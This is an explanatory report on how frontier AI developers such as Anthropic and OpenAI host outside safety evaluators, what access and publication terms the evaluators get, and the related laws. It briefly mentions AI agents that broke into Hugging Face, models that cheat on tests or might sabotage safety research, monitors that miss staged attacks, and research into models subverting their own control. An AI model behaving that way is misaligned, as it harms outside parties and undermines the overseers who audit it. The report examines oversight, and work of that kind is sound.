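The state comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from a company that sells IT services, reports that the city had received only two complaints and had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17.

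This was a back-check of the regulator, and it found an even wider gap than the back-checks of Gujarat's auditors did. It also shows why complaints are a poor way to find biased software: a rejected applicant usually doesn't know which tool scored the application or how it scored everyone else. The law firm DLA Piper expects the criticism to lead to stricter enforcement.

The law may have had some effect even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using automated tools. The published audits don't contain enough information to tell whether that made hiring fairer, which depends on how biased the tools were compared with the people who replaced them.

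The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. In another review, the comptroller noted that New York relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026).

### Auditing when there is no agreed measure

A back-check like Gujarat's would work for some claims about AI. If an auditor reports that a model cheats in 1% of test runs, a second tester could repeat a random fifth of the runs without warning and compare the results. The two testers would first have to agree on what counts as cheating, and the sepsis study shows how much a definition can matter. They would also have to act quickly, since Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

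Nobody has measured the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe, so there is no measurement to repeat. METR and Anthropic can compare their reasons for calling that risk low, but they can't check whether they are right. A regulator therefore couldn't use the accuracy bonus that the researchers paid auditors in Gujarat.

One way around this is to test the auditor instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. AI researchers already do something similar in auditing games. An overseer could include models with planted flaws in an auditor's ordinary work, which would at least catch an auditor who wasn't really looking. But auditors in AuditBench succeeded far more often with some methods of planting flaws than with others, so a good score wouldn't guarantee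 that an auditor could find the flaws that matter most.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could all take the same readings, and each visit lasted about a day. Few organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one question. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. Researchers have also proposed paying AI auditors from a common pool, which doesn't require random assignment. However, Duflo and colleagues argue that fixed pay works poorly if companies can still choose a lenient auditor.

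Gujarat's plants also had legal limits that they couldn't rewrite, and a regulator that sometimes cut off their electricity. The threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed was set by Anthropic's own safety policy. An auditor can check whether a company has kept to such a policy, but the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

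## On what terms auditors work, and who disputes them

A frontier AI developer usually writes its own safety policy, and it also uses private contracts to set what outside auditors may see, which questions they may study and what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their evaluators published enough about their contracts for outsiders to compare them.

### When the developer approves the report

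Until recently, a developer could usually stop an evaluator from publishing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts with outside testers. One contract required OpenAI's written approval before a tester published anything. It also made its own terms confidential, along with anything the tester learned by using an unreleased model. A tester who found a dangerous flaw in such a model couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

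Under the looser terms in another excerpt, researchers could publish non-commercial results about the public version of a model without approval, and most confidentiality rules lapsed after two years. OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect secrets and correct factual errors, and evaluators including METR and Apollo Research published after these reviews.

OpenAI offered all its testers money or free use of its models, though some declined. It never made payment depend on the results, but a tester who wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the same reason when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

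Anthropic's older contracts also gave it a veto. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed what the company's February 2026 risk report said about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), SecureBio received the unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material. Over two months it sent more than 70 further questions, which Anthropic answered. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

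### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to internal systems, data and staff, close to what the company's own risk assessors have. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access.

The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company computers. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. It withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. The company argues that a leak about architecture could do a lot of damage, because METR also works with its competitors, and that such details seldom matter for assessing risk. It can approve exceptions when they do matter.

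Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs to answer a narrow question, and must approve the report before the evaluator publishes it. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make them remove certain kinds of information, but they may state publicly whether they think the removal was justified. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic's other evaluators are at earlier stages, with less access and fewer rights to publish.

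Anthropic still decides whether information belongs to one of the protected categories. Suppose METR found that a monitor missed half the staged attacks in a test, and Anthropic ruled that the figure was protected. METR would have to delete the figure, but it could still publish its opinion of the monitor and object to the redaction. Readers would know that some evidence was missing, but not how strong it was.

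METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November report on the speed of research at the company, so that report doesn't show how these narrower rules will work.

METR's October 20 review of Anthropic's risk report was also done under the older terms. It shows how redactions can mislead readers even when they don't hide the verdict. METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. 春夏冬 reports that the private version described past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitors responded. After reading about these cases, METR thought that the monitors were weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It urged Anthropic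 to publish four of the redacted pieces of information.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. Later that month, OpenAI listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

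*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the lab's contract in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will study the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and other misaligned behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and can read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a record of those requests and OpenAI's answers.

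The contract forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a report on a similar model could be what the public needs. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could then act on a serious problem that Transluce can't mention in public.

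Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo people to spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules for publishing two reports. Under these rules, OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

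Under an extra restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has no access to the relevant logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat the story. The rule keeps mistaken rumours out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish true stories that are hard to document.

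METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some.

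The table compares these pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessors, with a few exclusions | Selected models, records and staff |
| Choice of question | Broad: the level of risk, incidents and how safeguards work | One agreed subject for each evaluator, with some freedom inside it |
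| Payment | None for METR's investigation from August to October; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

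Anthropic's terms give an evaluator more freedom on most of these points. But both companies accepted their arrangements voluntarily, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to extend the evaluator's access or to invite it back.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

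Access to internal messages and engineers matters because a developer's records don't always show what its staff know. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board that one of their teams had seen. An evaluator who asked those leaders for a list of problems wouldn't have learned of the board, but one who could read internal messages or talk to the right engineer might have.

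OpenAI replied to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI held them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The published terms seem to support that conclusion.

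### The conditions evaluators ask for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they would consider credible in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would probably get more access if companies agreed. They want every frontier AI company to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

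1. Evaluators are independent, control their own reports and have no other significant business with the company.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests such as privacy and security.
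4. Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers or other outsiders.

Anthropic nearly meets the fifth condition on access, but its exclusion of model architecture goes beyond the exception the condition allows. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of it. Transluce's contract also lets OpenAI ask for the removal of any "non-public information", a much broader category than the interests listed in the letter.

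OpenAI does better on the second condition because it is bringing in four organisations, while Anthropic has given its deepest access to one. METR and Apollo will both study how models behave during training, so readers may be able to compare their conclusions and learn from any disagreement, which they couldn't do with a single evaluator. OpenAI also partly meets the third condition by letting Transluce send its unredacted findings to a board committee and raise concerns with the committee directly.

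Neither company can easily satisfy the fourth condition alone, because the threat comes from its own power to withdraw access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The same report shows how a company can narrow an investigation while it is under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has verified the split.

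The forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should work under, and counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the standard's early uses. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could see which terms a company refused without comparing differently written contracts. But the signatories call the standard only a start, and want someone to enforce such conditions.

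### How much assurance an audit gives

Even under ideal terms, a six-week study of one set of tests can't support the same conclusion as years of continuous inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

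Levels of auditing differ largely in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company claims that it monitors every training run. At a low level, an auditor might read the list of runs and check that each has a monitoring record. This would catch an honest mistake, but a company that wanted to hide a run could leave it off the list. To catch that, the auditor would need separate evidence, such as records of electricity or chip use, and some reason to believe that the company hadn't altered those too.

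On this scale, Transluce's pilot probably belongs near the bottom, because OpenAI selects the models and tests and the pilot lasts only six weeks. METR's team at Anthropic can look for evidence more freely and for longer, but Anthropic still controls the systems that hold the evidence. That arrangement may be enough if the main danger is that honest staff have overlooked a problem, but it would not be enough for a treaty between rival countries, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

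The levels would also make it harder to oversell a report. "Audited by METR" could describe a weekend with a public chatbot or eleven weeks of interviews, but with a stated level, a customer would know roughly how much checking the auditor did. A level doesn't measure safety, because an auditor could establish to a very high standard that a company's safeguards are poor.

### What the law requires

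The EU AI Act leaves much of the checking to developers. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, and requires a conformity assessment before such a system goes on sale. For most of the uses it lists, the provider does this assessment itself. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider needs an outside "notified body" unless it has fully applied recognised European standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside body.

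Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The EU's 2025 code of practice gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to test these models internally and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

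California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much third parties were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that it used none. But the law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a self-assessment some legal weight. It also requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, including models they never release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

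New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach to California's. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours but doesn't make them hire an auditor.

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November pilots as a way of fulfilling this pledge. OpenAI may well be right, because the pledge is general enough to cover either six weeks of limited access or a permanent team with full access.

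Amodei proposed firmer rules in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block dangerous training runs, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under such a law, a company could no longer remove evaluators because of an unfavorable report.

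For now, even a parliament can struggle to see the evidence. On November 27, the chair of the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's heavily redacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the unredacted version or the missing information, for the same reasons the company had given for the redactions, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

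### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that embedding METR at Anthropic would be worse than useless. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic, that it doesn't have enough staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. To Gyges, calling this a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

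Part of the evidence for the first reason comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

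Ties can also form during an investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team studying Anthropic's research had been discussing a job there. Anthropic made an offer, which the team member declined. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. That is a reasonable way to handle one case, but AI companies want to hire people who can assess frontier models, and even the hope of an offer can influence an evaluator. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which might reduce the problem.

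Other critics point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI came to the subject through it, and some went to work for AI companies while others became evaluators. Even if everyone is honest, this shared background could lead both groups to study the same dangers and neglect others, much as models from different companies can share blind spots. It might also incline evaluators who entered the field because they feared AI to find it dangerous.

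METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. An evaluator that wanted only to please its hosts would probably not have published the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey or questioned whether the company had already crossed its warning threshold. But METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, which fits Gyges's view as well as it fits Anthropic's.

Gyges wrote the criticism a month before Anthropic announced that METR's team could publish without the company's approval, so it doesn't take that freedom into account. Being free to publish doesn't answer the point about revocable authority, however. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. Both know the institution from the inside, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the examiners can call on a regulator with the power to make the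 bank change. METR can publish a warning but has to rely on others to act on it.

METR is therefore better described as a source of information than as a check. Outsiders would still know much less about Anthropic without it, but a legislator who hears "like a bank examiner" may conclude that a regulator isn't needed. The signatories of the forum's letter, one of whom works at METR, also say that embedded evaluators should complement other oversight, not replace it.

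### Access and evidence

People also dispute what evaluators can learn even with perfect access. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the worry. In *AuditBench*, looking inside a model helped little when the auditor couldn't interpret what it found, and the same could happen with a company's internal records.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view.

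An auditor can use records to check whether a company monitored every training run in June, but when an auditor assesses the claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low, the public mostly learns the auditor's opinion. So Cotra wants companies to publish much more of the evidence itself. Researchers can't develop shared standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

Anthropic replies that publishing everything would be dangerous, because some of it could help malicious people or competitors. It would rather show the evidence to a trusted evaluator, who then publishes conclusions and as much of the reasoning as possible. This is sensible if there are few secrets and readers have good reason to trust the evaluator. It works less well when most of the important evidence is secret, as it was in METR's November report.

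A second evaluator with the same access would help, because the public could see whether the two separately reached the same conclusions. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at its highest level. But they would also need comparable methods, a point Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, made at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that repeating another evaluator's test may require access to the model's weights. The software around a model also matters, because a weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one. Two evaluators testing the same model with different tools could therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

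### Who would do the work, and who would pay

Very few people do this kind of work. METR has six people inside Anthropic and is preparing two assessments at OpenAI, while Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. Anthropic's contract separates the METR team working there from the rest of METR's staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the team can't freely ask colleagues outside it for help.

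People have disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Before these agreements, an Anthropic employee argued that no third party could carry out a full audit, while METR thought companies' reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. The two problems reinforce each other, since few people will train for work that companies don't allow, and companies can put off allowing it because few people are trained. The EU's code of practice could also prolong the shortage, because it excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator.

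Large consulting firms could supply more people. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture and its specialist AI unit, Faculty, would evaluate its models and test its safeguards. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this field over five years, 春夏冬 reports. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. It would prefer funding from government or a fund with several contributors, but neither arrangement exists yet.

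This arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own definition of independence, which requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it also helps its clients adopt Claude, so the partnership seems to break the condition in the forum's letter that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Arthur Andersen also had other business with Enron, and earned more from it than from the audit.

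Non-profit evaluators can avoid this conflict by refusing payment, as METR and Transluce have done, but then they depend on donors and can't grow quickly. Anthropic is discussing trials in which non-profits pay for some of their own embedded work. It also plans to propose, by December 15, ways for governments to support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A common fund would help most if contributing companies couldn't choose their own evaluators.

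Developers' best practical argument for continuing to assess themselves is that few outsiders have the computing power and expertise that some tests need. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve in fields such as biology and hacking. It showed outsiders its methods and results over several weeks rather than asking them to repeat the expensive experiment. It changed the final experiment in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

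This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers and probably made the experiment better, but it left OpenAI in charge of producing the data. A reviewer can notice a developer's poor analysis but may miss badly run training or the omission of an awkward result. Someone could reduce that risk with few resources by rerunning a small random sample of the experiments.

Developers also have commercial reasons to look for faults in their own systems. A bank won't keep using a coding agent that leaks its customers' records, and a developer that finds the leak first can fix it before losing the bank's business. This incentive is strongest when the harm falls on paying customers. It is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and weaker still for a catastrophe so large that the developer would never have to pay for the damage.

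Some opponents of mandatory audits suspect the motives of the companies that ask for them. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra, while a smaller competitor would have to find staff, offices and security procedures. Several leading companies supported embedded evaluators in September, which could be because the idea is sensible or because it suits them.

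But Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking commercial advantage would be unlikely to request. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size, as SB 53 does with its strictest requirements. Sacks's charge would carry more weight against a law that let the largest developers write the audit standards and keep choosing their own auditors, as they do under the voluntary agreements of 2026.
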